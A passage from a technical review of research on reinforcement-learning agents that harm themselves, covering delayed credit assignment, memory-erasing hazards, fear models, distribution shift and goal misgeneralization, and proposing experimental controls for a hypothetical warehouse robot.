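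Neither result involved assigning credit across a million steps. Cherepanov and colleagues trained their network to copy demonstrations, so each example already contained the right action. Nangue Tasse and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but the reward in training came at most a few steps after the end of a 16-step corridor.

Keeping a memory is also easier than revising it. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a maze with a series of corridors, in which new cues replace old ones. GTrXL, a transformer designed for reinforcement learning, produced no meaningful results when the task clearly required rewriting memory. A robot needs this skill if engineers repair it after each fault, because it has to replace an outdated record of whether its controller works.

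Progress on credit assignment is harder to find. According to *RLBenchNet* (2025), some transformers and a newer design called Mamba did well on a task where an agent must fetch a key to open a door. But the board in that test is only eight cells wide, and Ni and colleagues had already found an advantage for transformers at moderate lengths. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to judge actions in hindsight, and its key-and-door corridor is ten cells long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that papers use such different tasks and models that comparing them is nearly impossible. It adds that the effects of storing or retrieving a memory can appear long after the point where current methods stop looking.

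Some methods try to signal a delayed loss earlier. RUDDER, which Meinert and colleagues discuss, trains a network to predict an episode's total reward from the part seen so far, and the agent receives its reward at the steps where the prediction changes. If the predictor learned what the controller tile does, the prediction would drop as soon as the robot stepped on the tile. But training the predictor requires the total rewards of completed episodes, and a robot living one uninterrupted life never completes an episode.

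In October 2026, Meinert and colleagues still cited the 2023 mazes as evidence that transformers improve memory without improving long-range credit assignment. They found no system that had demonstrated both abilities in a single continuing life. A delay of several hundred steps is therefore still a plausible explanation for why an agent with an excellent memory keeps damaging itself.

### Damage that erases what the agent learned

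A long memory does not help an agent if the damage erases that memory. Miles studied this problem in small worlds where the environment can change an agent's sensors, available actions or learning program. These worlds have no episodes, so a change lasts unless the world contains a way to undo it.

Miles started with a ten-by-ten version of the whisky room from section 3. The agent earns a point whenever it reaches the goal, and then returns to its starting cell. Stepping on the whisky permanently raises its exploration rate to 0.9. A plain Q-learning agent had no way to avoid this, since it knew nothing about the whisky before stepping on it and couldn't lower its exploration rate afterwards.

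Miles then added "java", which lowers the exploration rate to 0.05. Q-learning learned to drink the java and avoid the whisky. In section 3, Q-learning ignored the harm of being drunk, but Miles's whisky gives no bonus, so the agent has no incentive to return to it. A drunk agent also wanders at random, which helps it find the java, and a sober one can follow its usual route to the goal. The reward curves don't show whether the agent had learned that whisky was harmful or just had no reason to go near it.

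Finally, Miles added "soap", which clears the agent's Q-table. With soap in the room, Q-learning earned little reward, because clearing the table also erased anything the agent had learned about soap, leaving it no reason to avoid the next bar.

This kind of failure can happen only to an embedded agent, since the world must be able to alter the agent's memory. It still isn't a Cartesian blind spot, because an agent that understood its own construction perfectly would be just as ignorant after the wipe, although it might have prepared by leaving itself a note. The agent lacks evidence, which a log kept outside its memory could supply.

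### An agent that tests changes on a copy

Miles's remedy is an agent called just-copy-it. It uses Q-learning until it comes across something that would modify it, then makes a copy of itself to try the modification. The copy can't make further copies and avoids further modifications. The original waits 1,000 steps, recording the copy's reward, and then deletes the copy. If the copy earned more per step than the original had before the trial, the original accepts the modification too.

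This agent usually avoided the whisky and learned to avoid the soap permanently. It also accepted useful changes, such as a lower exploration rate and longer "legs" that let it move two squares at a time. Because the copy took the risk, the original kept its table and could record the result. Miles notes that the method would fail if the soap could also erase other agents' memories.

The comparison with plain Q-learning was uneven because the copying agent had five extra actions and five extra sensors. Four of the actions created a copy, one for each direction, and the fifth deleted it. Four of the sensors showed whether moving to a neighbouring cell would modify the agent, and the fifth reported the copy's reward. The designer had therefore told the agent which moves could harm it, which an agent with a blind spot would fail to work out.

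Miles argues that plain Q-learning would gain nothing from this equipment and would only create and delete copies at random. Miles also argues that just-copy-it could do without the four detectors if it treated every new kind of cell as a possible modification. Both claims are plausible, but Miles gives no results for either.

In one run the copying agent wrongly drank the whisky because the copy that drank it first happened to earn more than the original had. Such errors are more likely when rewards are rare or vary a lot. A longer trial would make them less likely, but the agent earns almost nothing while it waits, and it has to wait again for every new substance.

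The agent also can't detect effects that take longer than the trial. It consistently refused a camera that would have let it see several cells away, because the camera made its Q-table too large to learn in the time allowed. Harm can be slow too, as in Miles's example of a bomb that takes a million steps to explode. The earlier calculation shows that at $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount rate Miles used, a perfect agent would accept a loss ten times the bonus if it was more than 229 steps away, so a 1,000-step trial is long enough. At 0.999, the trial would be too short to reveal such a loss between 1,000 and 2,301 steps away, even though a perfect agent would refuse it.

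Miles suggests that the agent could leave behind a sleeping copy of itself that wakes if the agent's reward falls too low. But a modification might disable the mechanism that wakes the copy. Another suggestion is to end each trial when the agent is confident of the result instead of after a fixed time. This would make the result depend less on luck, but it wouldn't protect against the bomb.

### The file-organising task

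Miles also tested the copying agent in a setting closer to real software. The agent moves along a row of files and sorts their lines while a simulated user keeps adding, changing and deleting files. It earns a point for each line it corrects and loses a tenth of a point for each swap. It starts with bubble sort. Three of the files are programs that modify any agent that runs them: one adds quicksort, which usually needs fewer swaps, another removes both sorting methods, and the third clears the Q-table.

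Over 500,000 steps, the copying agent learned to sort files, ran the program that added quicksort and avoided the harmful programs. A Q-learning agent that couldn't run programs did reasonably well with bubble sort, but another that could run them lost its ability to sort and earned no reward.

The agent that couldn't run programs was safe only because it lacked the dangerous action. The agent that lost its sorting methods is mainly an example of section 4's problem, because it could learn about the harm only by suffering it permanently. That agent also faced the program that clears the table, so its failure doesn't show how much damage lost memory would have done by itself. The soap experiment is better evidence of that.

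### Forgetting a disaster by avoiding it

An agent can also lose what it learned without any damage to its memory. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that a deep Q-network can forget a disaster because it has learned to avoid it. The network usually trains on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Once the last disaster drops out of the buffer, later training can raise the network's estimated value of the action that caused it.

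Keeping every past step doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose ten disasters have occurred in a million steps and each update uses 32 steps drawn at random. About one update in 3,000 will include a disaster, and that share falls the longer the agent avoids disasters. This forgetting doesn't happen with a table, because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game called Adventure Seeker. A player moves left or right on a hill that slopes upwards to the right, and earns more reward the higher it stands. If it goes too far in either direction, it falls off and the episode ends. The network soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it came to always move right, over the edge. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the network kept failing at a constant rate.

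Their solution was to train a second network, a "fear model", to estimate the probability $F(s)$ that a disaster will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on separate stores of dangerous and safe states, with half of its examples from each, so the disasters never disappear from its data. The main network then learns from the target

$$r+\max_b Q(s',b)-\lambda F(s'),$$

where $\lambda$ here sets the size of the penalty. (They leave out the discount rate in this formula.) On Adventure Seeker, agents with the fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes.

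Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the original network disasters more often during training, but this did no better than ordinary DQN, so keeping the record was not enough. The warning seems to have mattered, and it had to come early enough for the agent to act on it. On Cart-Pole, a warning five steps before failure was sometimes too late to keep the pole from falling, so they extended it to 20 steps. The method did not always reduce disasters. In the Atari game Seaquest, it raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

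The fear model still needs some disasters to train on. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) instead had a "parent" provide a few examples of dangerous behaviour. The agent received a fear signal when its recent views resembled these examples, and it learned to avoid deaths that the game did not penalise. Changing the fear threshold produced a range of behaviour that Sanchez and colleagues compare to anxiety disorders.

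In Lipton and colleagues' games, nothing damaged the agent's own machinery. If the parcel robot avoids the controller tile for a long time and then starts stepping on it again, this kind of forgetting is a likely explanation. If forgetting is the cause, the robot should also start stepping on the conveyor tile again after avoiding it for just as long.

### Controls for delay and lost memory

To test for a credit-assignment failure, an experimenter can train separate robots with delays of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 steps between the tile and the harm, for both the controller tile and the conveyor tile. A longer delay also lowers the discounted loss, so a robot might have good reason to step on a tile whose harm comes later. The experimenter can keep the discounted loss at 50 points by raising a single loss of 50 to $50/\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of 100 steps,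 the loss becomes about 137 points. Large rewards can make training less stable, so both tiles need the same adjustment.

A robot that has trouble assigning credit should avoid both tiles when the delay is short and start stepping on both at about the same longer delay. Credit assignment is an especially convincing explanation if that delay matches a known limit in the learning program, like the 30 steps in bsuite. A robot with a blind spot may step on the controller tile even when the fault is immediate, as the Q-learning agents did with the whisky.

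Another control is to signal the harm immediately. If we do this by subtracting the discounted loss from the robot's reward as soon as it steps on the tile, and removing the later loss so that it doesn't count twice, a success would not show which problem the robot had. The change would also stop a robot with a blind spot, because the penalty no longer depends on what the fault does to the robot's later choices.

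A more informative test adds a warning light that comes on when the robot steps on either tile and stays on. The light doesn't change the reward, but it lets the robot distinguish a damaged run from a healthy one, so standard methods can attribute the later loss to the tile. If the robot learns to avoid the conveyor tile but still steps on the controller tile, hidden delay is no longer a good explanation for the difference.

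Meinert and colleagues recommend testing memory separately from credit assignment. The experimenter could show the robot a colour at the loading bay and reward it for choosing the matching shelf after the same delay as in the fault. For an agent that writes its own notes, *HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It measures how likely a model is to answer correctly with its old memory and with its updated one, with the rest of its input unchanged. This helps to separate bad notes from reasoning errors or tool failures. The experimenter could compare the parcel robot's memory from before and after a fault in the same way.

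If the damage erases memory, the separate log from section 4 can be used to test whether the missing record matters. After each wipe, one robot could retrain on the full log and another on a log of the same length without the damaging episodes. If only the robot with the full log learns to avoid the tile, the missing record caused the failure. If neither learns, the robot may still have an ordinary difficulty with rare events, since extra examples of disasters didn't help Lipton and colleagues' network.

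The matched external hazard, a jammed conveyor belt, leaves the robot's memory intact, so the robot can learn about the conveyor tile more easily than about the tile that damages it. The experimenter can correct for this by clearing the robot's memory whenever the belt jams, or by restoring the log after both kinds of harm. If the robot repeats both mistakes when its memory is wiped and avoids both when the log is restored, memory loss explains its behaviour. A blind spot becomes a serious possibility only if the robot has the log for both and still steps on the tile that damages it.

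## Ruling out unfamiliar situations

A robot with a complete record of its past accidents may still encounter the controller tile in surroundings unlike any in the record. If it then steps on the tile, the new surroundings alone may explain why. Trained agents can be surprisingly sensitive to such a distribution shift.

### A bridge that moves by one cell

In the lava world, another of Leike and colleagues' small rooms, a bridge crosses the lake of lava between the agent and its goal. The bridge stays in the same place throughout training. In the test it is one cell further up or down, a layout the agent has never seen.

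After training, Rainbow averaged a return of -72.5 in the test room and A2C averaged -78.5, when the best possible return was about 40. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode. The agents could see the whole board, so they had the information they needed to find the new bridge. But the same moves had always worked in training, and they had never been trained to look for it. Leike and colleagues deliberately kept varied layouts out of training, because an agent that had seen many bridge positions would hardly find a new one unfamiliar.

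Lava is an external hazard, so these agents would have failed in the same way whatever they understood about their own hardware. If engineers move the controller tile and the parcel robot then steps on it, that is no better evidence of a blind spot than walking into lava. The same is true of a language-model agent that damages its own files in an unusual software setup.

An average return also combines failures that an experimenter should count separately. An agent that bumps into a wall for all 100 steps scores -100 but comes to no harm. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) describes lava tests that count catastrophes separately from episodes in which the agent runs out of time. For the parcel robot, this means counting how often it steps onto the tile instead of relying on total reward.

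Çağatan and Zhao also tested their four language models on the lava world, again without training, and average scores ranged from about -7 to -55. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, too few for wandering alone to explain the lowest score, so that model must have been entering the lava. In one failure they traced, GPT-5-mini moved up while still beneath a lava tile because it had wrongly concluded that it was in line with the gap. These models had never learned the bridge's old position, so their trouble was reading the grid. Smaller models did well on the task after reinforcement learning.

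### Lost competence and the wrong goal

An agent in a new situation can lose its competence and bump into walls, or it can remain competent and pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had led to the coin during training.

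They call this goal misgeneralization. Their formal definition compares the explanation that an agent is optimising some reward function with the explanation that it is an unoptimised program. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if the first explanation makes its observed behaviour more probable, but the agent earns little of the intended reward.

In the warehouse, a confused robot would blunder onto the controller tile about as often as onto any comparable cell. A robot that had learned to avoid the loading bay, but not the tile itself, might go straight to the tile at its new location for the bonus. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. An experimenter could get a similar baseline by making the controller tile invisible and harmless and counting how often the robot crosses it, then compare that count with the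 robot's visits to the real tile.

A robot with a blind spot would also head straight for the tile to get the five points, because it predicts no loss. If the robot moves competently toward the tile, we can therefore rule out confusion, but we can't tell whether the cause is a blind spot or a misgeneralised goal.

The two failures may also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world should make an incompetent planner safer. But if the planner has the wrong goal, a better model may only help it pursue that goal.

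### How much variety is enough

Broader training can remove goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Later work shows that the share of levels needed depends on the task and the training method.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. Only layouts with the cheese elsewhere could teach it that the corner was not the goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such layouts in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. The average return of a mouse that always goes to the corner is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha\leq\varepsilon$, the mouse may keep the wrong goal.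 Suppose one warehouse layout in 200 puts the controller tile away from the loading bay. Ignoring those layouts lowers the robot's average return by at most half a percent of the maximum, so training could easily stop before correcting the error.

With layouts drawn at random, the mouse needed about 10% of informative layouts in the corner maze and in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a third task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the layouts with the highest regret, defined as

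$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in layout $\theta$. They prove that a policy whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum will be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on any mixture of the available layouts. The most advanced version they tested could edit layouts and knew the best possible score in each. It held up well in all three tasks, even when only one layout in 100,000 was informative. When it had to estimate the best score from the mouse's own attempts, it did worse than random layouts on the keys and chests.

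That estimate could fail badly with a robot that damages itself. It subtracts the robot's current average return in a layout from the highest return the robot has achieved there. If the robot has stepped on the controller tile in every attempt, even its best return includes the damage, and the layout appears to have almost no regret. The experimenter would need to work out the best possible score independently.

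If two goals lead to the same behavior in every training layout, a perfect training score doesn't show which one the agent learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in other environments.

The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them to find a second one. The agents chose fairly coherently between pairs of objects they had not faced in training. A single score for each object predicted which of two an agent would choose more often, with about 90% accuracy on pairs left out of the fit. Agents remained attracted to features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second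 goal lacked those features. Adding varied layouts at the end of training may therefore leave part of the parcel robot's early attraction to bonus tiles intact.

It is also hard to guess which feature an agent has learned to pursue. Brown and Young's agents generally responded more to shape than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

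Varying the training situations may not help if they vary along the wrong dimension. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a language model that mixed two patterns of behaviour. One answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy there from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical. The model could still answer the B questions, but training had selected the pattern that refused them. With six labels, training on any three could lead to refusals on the other three. The model was artificially constructed, so the result doesn't establish how common such failures are, but it does show that a robot might step on a relabelled tile without having lost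 the ability to avoid it.

### Damage that makes the world unfamiliar

Unlike a moved bridge, which changes the agent's surroundings from outside, self-damage is a change the agent causes itself. After the fault, the parcel robot repeatedly selects north and ends up further east, which never happened before. A cracked lens would likewise give it images unlike any in its training.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the title's term for shifts that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. They contrast these with shifts that would happen anyway, such as snow on the roads for a crash predictor trained in summer. They worried mainly about systems that benefit from the shift, such as a news recommender that drives away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. A robot that breaks its own controller is usually worse off,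 but its own action has also caused the unfamiliar inputs it faces.

Whether this is strictly a shift depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) define a shift as a change in the rules that generate starting states, observations, actions, transitions or rewards. If the warehouse's rules always included the fault, the robot has only entered a part of the world that its training didn't cover. If the controller is part of the robot, the fault changes how the robot turns its policy into actions. Either way, the robot lacks experience of the damaged state, and an experimenter has to account for that.

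Little research exists on the kinds of shift that most resemble self-damage. None of the studies Wibowo and colleagues selected for their survey tested a change in the observation mechanism or in how the agent's policy is implemented. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) analyzes shifts that hide some of an agent's inputs but leaves out those that change the agent's decision.

Damage can also be hard to notice. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. After a shift, it starts there only 30% of the time, but its camera now produces mirror images, so it still sees "left" 70% of the time. It can discover that something is wrong only when it moves. A program that raises an alarm at unusual images would therefore miss this fault at first.

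Damage puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation, so clumsy behaviour afterwards is weak evidence about the choice that led to it. Two robots might both step on the controller tile, after which one drives in circles and the other copes well. Their total rewards would be very different even though they made the same mistake. A third robot might always avoid the tile but be helpless if someone else broke its controller. The experimenter therefore needs to measure separately how often an intact robot steps on the tile and how much reward it gets after being put in a standard damaged state.

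### Training from damaged states

Robotics engineers already train machines to cope with damage. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) describes a floating robot with eight thrusters. Each command $u_i$ produces an actual thrust setting of

$$u_i^{\text{applied}}=s_iu_i+\delta_i,$$

where $s_i=0$ represents a dead thruster and a positive $\delta_i$ represents a valve that is stuck open. At the start of each episode, the program gives a random number of thrusters a fault, and the maximum rises from zero to four over the course of training.

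Experience of damage is not always enough. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) trained simulated robots with weakened joints. The robots did better when a second network estimated each joint's health from recent observations and actions.

Other experiments introduce the damage later. In *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025), researchers trained a simulated arm in good condition, then halved its motor power or bent one of its links by 45 degrees. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), researchers cut through half of a soft robot's actuators during training, and it still learned almost as well as an undamaged one. In all of these studies the researchers imposed the damage, so the results concern coping with damage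 rather than avoiding it.

For the parcel robot, an experimenter could start a fifth of the training episodes with the fault already active, so that the robot gets plenty of experience working with a bad controller. These episodes should begin in many different places, or the robot may learn to cope only where they usually start. They don't show the robot what causes the fault, so it also needs to encounter the controller tile in ordinary episodes. If it still steps on the tile after this training, unfamiliarity with the damaged state is no longer a good explanation.

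This control can also change whether stepping on the tile is a mistake. At $\gamma=0.99$, losing half a point per step adds up to a loss of about 41 points. If practice helped the robot compensate so well that it lost only 0.05 points per step, the total loss would fall to about 4 points, less than the five-point bonus. That much compensation is unlikely when half the moves are random, but plausible for a weak motor. The experimenter should therefore recalculate the best choice after training, using what the robot actually earns when damaged.

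### Two hazards that are equally new

If engineers move the controller tile for a test, they should also move the conveyor tile to an equally unfamiliar place. They can swap the tiles' positions and colours between two groups of robots, so that neither location nor appearance makes one hazard easier to avoid. The consequences will still differ in how unfamiliar they are, because a scrambled controller disrupts the robot's movements and a jammed conveyor belt doesn't.

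A closer match would be an external event that produces the same inputs. A robot with a failed camera receives black images, and so does a robot in a warehouse where the lights have failed. If the two sequences of inputs are identical, they are equally novel, and any difference in what the robots learn must come from their internal workings or from how the program records events. The experimenter wants to isolate that difference. No external event can be matched this way to damage that overwrites a robot's parameters.

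Otherwise the experimenter needs some measure of novelty, and the obvious candidates, such as the size of the disturbance, are poor. Wibowo and colleagues discuss an experiment in which random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced a simulated runner's return by 84% when added to its observations, but by only 34% when added to its actions.

Matching the hazards by how much they reduce performance is not much better, because the reduction also depends on how hard the new situation is and on the learning algorithm. In Wibowo and colleagues' own gridworld, obstacles that had stood still began to move after 250 episodes. DQN recovered from this change better than from any other they tried, but it was the most harmful change for PPO.

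One partial solution is to train a fresh robot in each new situation from the start. The difference between its score and that of the robot trained elsewhere is a rough measure of how much unfamiliarity lowers the score. But unfamiliarity could lower the score equally in two situations that are strange in quite different ways, so a small difference between the controller and conveyor tiles should be treated as weak evidence.

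### Counting the examples needed to recover

Unfamiliarity fades with experience, so exact matching matters less. Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate effect of a shift, before the agent has learned from the new situation, separately from the agent's recovery time. An experimenter can similarly let copies of the parcel robot learn from 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 encounters with each tile in the new layout, to find how many encounters they need before they reliably avoid it.

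If unfamiliarity is the only problem, the robot should learn to avoid both tiles, though perhaps at different speeds. If it avoids the conveyor tile after 30 encounters but still steps on the controller tile after 3,000, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation. The new encounters must make up a large enough share of training, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents sometimes needed 10%. Training should also keep the old layouts so the robot doesn't forget rare disasters while it learns about new ones.

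Slow recovery is harder to interpret than no recovery. Early attractions can persist, as they did in Brown and Young's mazes, and the controller tile may be harder to learn about than the other tile. The Q-learning agent from the whisky experiments would be a useful comparison. More experience doesn't remove its blind spot, so if it appears to recover, something is wrong with the test.

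## Measuring whether an agent represents itself

Suppose the parcel robot keeps stepping on the controller tile after an experimenter has applied all the controls described so far. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether the robot fails to predict the fault, or predicts it but leaves it out when valuing the move, like the ignorant agents in section 2. These defects need different repairs, so it is worth looking for the prediction itself, either inside the network or in the pattern of the robot's choices.

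### Reading a position from a network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on another network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. To find out whether the robot's network registers a coming fault, an experimenter would record its activations at many moments, label each moment by whether a fault followed, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe does better than chance on moments it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the fault or something correlated with it.

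In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for rudimentary models of self and world. They trained agents to find a staircase in a 15-by-15 room from the video game NetHack, then sampled 230,000 moments from each agent's play. The probes predicted the agent's row and column separately.

At first the agents saw the whole map, so a successful probe might only have been reading the position off the input. In a later experiment, each agent had a recurrent memory and saw only a five-by-five window centred on itself. The team also excluded positions near the walls, because seeing a wall would have given the location away. The probes still got each coordinate right between 25% and 67% of the time, depending on the room and the type of probe. Guessing would have been right about 9% of the time, so the agents must have been keeping track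 of where they were.

Immertreu and colleagues concede that knowing a position does not distinguish a self-model from a world model. They leave it to future work to test whether altering the activations changes the agent's behaviour.

Like Alexei, the video game player in Demski and Garrabrant's survey, an agent could track its avatar perfectly without representing the memory and computation that select its moves. A Cartesian blind spot concerns that memory and computation, so when an agent damages itself, evidence that it tracks its avatar does not rule one out.

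### A robot that learned its own shape

Robots can learn the shape of their whole bodies as well as a position. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) let a robot arm move at random while five depth cameras recorded the space it filled. They used several thousand poses to train a network that predicts, from the arm's joint angles, how far any given point in space is from the arm's surface. This self-model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In simulation, a planner used such a model to find paths around an obstacle. The model classified 95 of the planner's paths as safe, and 92 of those were safe.

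The team then unplugged a motor's data cable, which froze one joint at 90 degrees. The program detected that the arm no longer matched the model. It searched for the joint angles that best explained the camera images and compared them with the commanded angles. The inferred angle for one joint stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command, which identified the dead motor. When the team attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred and commanded angles agreed, so the program attributed the mismatch to a change of shape. About 50 new observations were enough to update the model. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) describes a later self-model that adapted to a bent arm in a similar way.

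This diagnosis compares intended with executed actions, which the whisky-drinking Q-learning agent could not do. But it comes after the damage, and the model does not predict which movement will break a motor. The model also covers only the arm, not the network or the computer that runs it. If a fault had corrupted the self-model's own weights, the program would have found the same kind of mismatch and might have diagnosed a broken arm. Hod Lipson, whose laboratory did the work, calls this sort of self-awareness "trivial compared to that of humans" in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022).

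### Environments that simulate the agent

A behavioural test can reach past the body to the program that makes the choices. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, define an extended environment, which receives the agent's program $\pi$ as well as the history so far:

$$x_{n+1}=\mu(\pi,\;x_1y_1\dots x_ny_n).$$

Each $x$ is an observation with its reward, and each $y$ is an action. The environment $\mu$ can run a copy of the agent, so it can base rewards on what the agent would have done in another situation. The paper argues that an agent needs to consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well across many such environments, so its average score measures "self-reflection".

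In one of them, Tempting Button, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. Pushing it earns a point and ignoring it loses one. In the other rooms, the environment checks whether a copy of the agent would push a button if there were one. The agent loses a point if the copy would and gains one if it wouldn't. Always pushing therefore earns an average of -0.5 per turn, and never pushing earns +0.5. Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning, DQN and A2C averaged between -0.45 and -0.50, and PPO averaged -0.24.

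These agents never learned that being the kind of agent that pushes buttons lost them points elsewhere. But a good score would not prove that an agent represents itself. An evolution strategy scores whole policies by total reward, so it should learn to leave the button alone without any model of itself, just as it learned to leave the whisky alone.

The average score has its own problems. In a January 2022 version of the paper, which covers 25 environments, an agent that takes the first action that has never lost it a point in the current situation scored 0.76, compared with 0.52 for DQN and 0.07 for PPO. Alexander and colleagues attribute this result to the unsophisticated set of environments.

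All four standard agents scored higher after a modification called a reality check. The modified agent compares its recorded actions with those it would have chosen, and if any differ, it repeats its opening action from then on. Alexander and colleagues prove that this changes nothing in an ordinary environment, where the record always matches the agent's choices. If a damaged controller scrambled a parcel robot's moves and the program recorded the moves actually executed, a robot with a reality check would detect the first scrambled move, but would then select its opening action forever.

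Some of the environments relate more closely to how the agent learns and remembers. One rewards an agent for acting as a copy with half its learning rate would. Others reward it for acting as though it remembered only the last few turns, or remembered events that never happened. Success in these would be better evidence that an agent takes account of its own learning and memory. But the rewards still depend on hypothetical choices, while the harm from the controller tile depends on the moves the robot actually makes afterwards, so an agent could pass either kind of test and fail the other.

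### Memory left in the world

An agent's record of its past can be outside its network. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 board, with or without a visible path on the floor, and varied the number of weights each agent could learn. A simple Q-learning agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward on a board that showed the shortest path than one with 64 earned on a board with no path.

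The formal control is an "artifactless copy" of the environment. It keeps the same observations, actions, rewards and possible transitions, but changes the probabilities so that no observation guarantees anything about the past. If an agent would need more capacity to do as well in the copy as in the original, it has externalised some of its memory.

A path the experimenters drew is arguably more of a signpost than a memory, since it leads to a goal the agent may never have visited. Fixed landmarks also helped some agents, perhaps by making places easier to tell apart. Better evidence comes from boards where the agent's own movements left a fading trail. On these boards, a Q-learning agent with 256 weights per action did at least as well as a larger agent did without a trail, although nothing rewarded it for leaving the trail or using it.

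The parcel robot could rely on such marks too. Suppose its erratic driving after each fault scuffs the floor around the controller tile, and it learns to keep away from scuffed floor. Its network might then hold no record of which tile is dangerous. To check, the experimenter can run the same layout on a clean floor. If the robot steps on the tile again, it was depending on the marks.

External memory also complicates the matched external hazard. If a robot uses marks on the floor as memory, a machine that polishes the floor erases that memory without touching the robot. The experimenter has to decide in advance whether the marks count as part of the agent.

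### A world that contains the agent

In Lewandowski and colleagues' model, where the agent is a pattern in the computation that runs its whole world, the experimenter would have to make that decision exactly. The agent's internal state occupies a definite set of cells, and an update rule specifies how its inputs should change them. The experimenter could define self-damage as a lasting loss that follows from the agent's own action and changes those cells in a way the update rule would not. They could then log every instance, design a hazard that affects cells outside the agent but causes an equal loss, and rerun the same world with a single cell altered.

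Nobody has built this testbed. The paper uses Conway's Game of Life to show that suitable worlds exist, but does not suggest programming an agent in it. Its experiments have no external environment, so the agent observes only its own actions. The agent tries to keep acting in ways that a predictor can anticipate only if the predictor keeps learning. Deep linear networks sustained this behavior and a nonlinear network did not, but neither type was exposed to damage.

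A simpler version would be a gridworld that stores the agent's parameters in an array and has tiles that overwrite parts of that array. Miles's soap, which clears a Q-table, already does something similar. This version would lose the uniform physics but keep an exact record of what each tile changed.

### Recovering a model from choices

An experimenter who can't inspect a network can still infer what it represents from its decisions. The term "world model" remains ambiguous, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), and one can view even a policy as containing one implicitly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes that idea precise by proving that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to estimate how the environment responds to each action.

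The method offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Imagine a parcel robot that accepts instructions and whose controller is already scrambling half its moves. The robot must select "north" in a certain cell 100 times, and it can succeed either by ending up north at most $k$ times or by ending up north more than $k$ times. Its first move commits it to one of these goals. The experimenter repeats the offer with different values of $k$ to find where the robot's preference switches, which shows how often it expects the move to work.

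With four directions, selecting north moves the robot north 62.5% of the time, because a quarter of the random replacements also go north. A robot that takes the fault into account should switch at around $k = 62$ or 63. One that assumes its selections are always executed would bet on ending up north even at $k = 99$. To test a matched external hazard, the experimenter could repeat the questions with an intact robot on an oily floor that diverts its moves just as often.

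This could reveal a gap in the robot's predictions about damage to itself that a simpler question would miss. The robot might correctly expect the tile to cause a fault, and even expect a fault light to come on, but still plan as though its later moves will go where it sends them. The goals should therefore cover both the start of the fault and the results of moves chosen afterwards.

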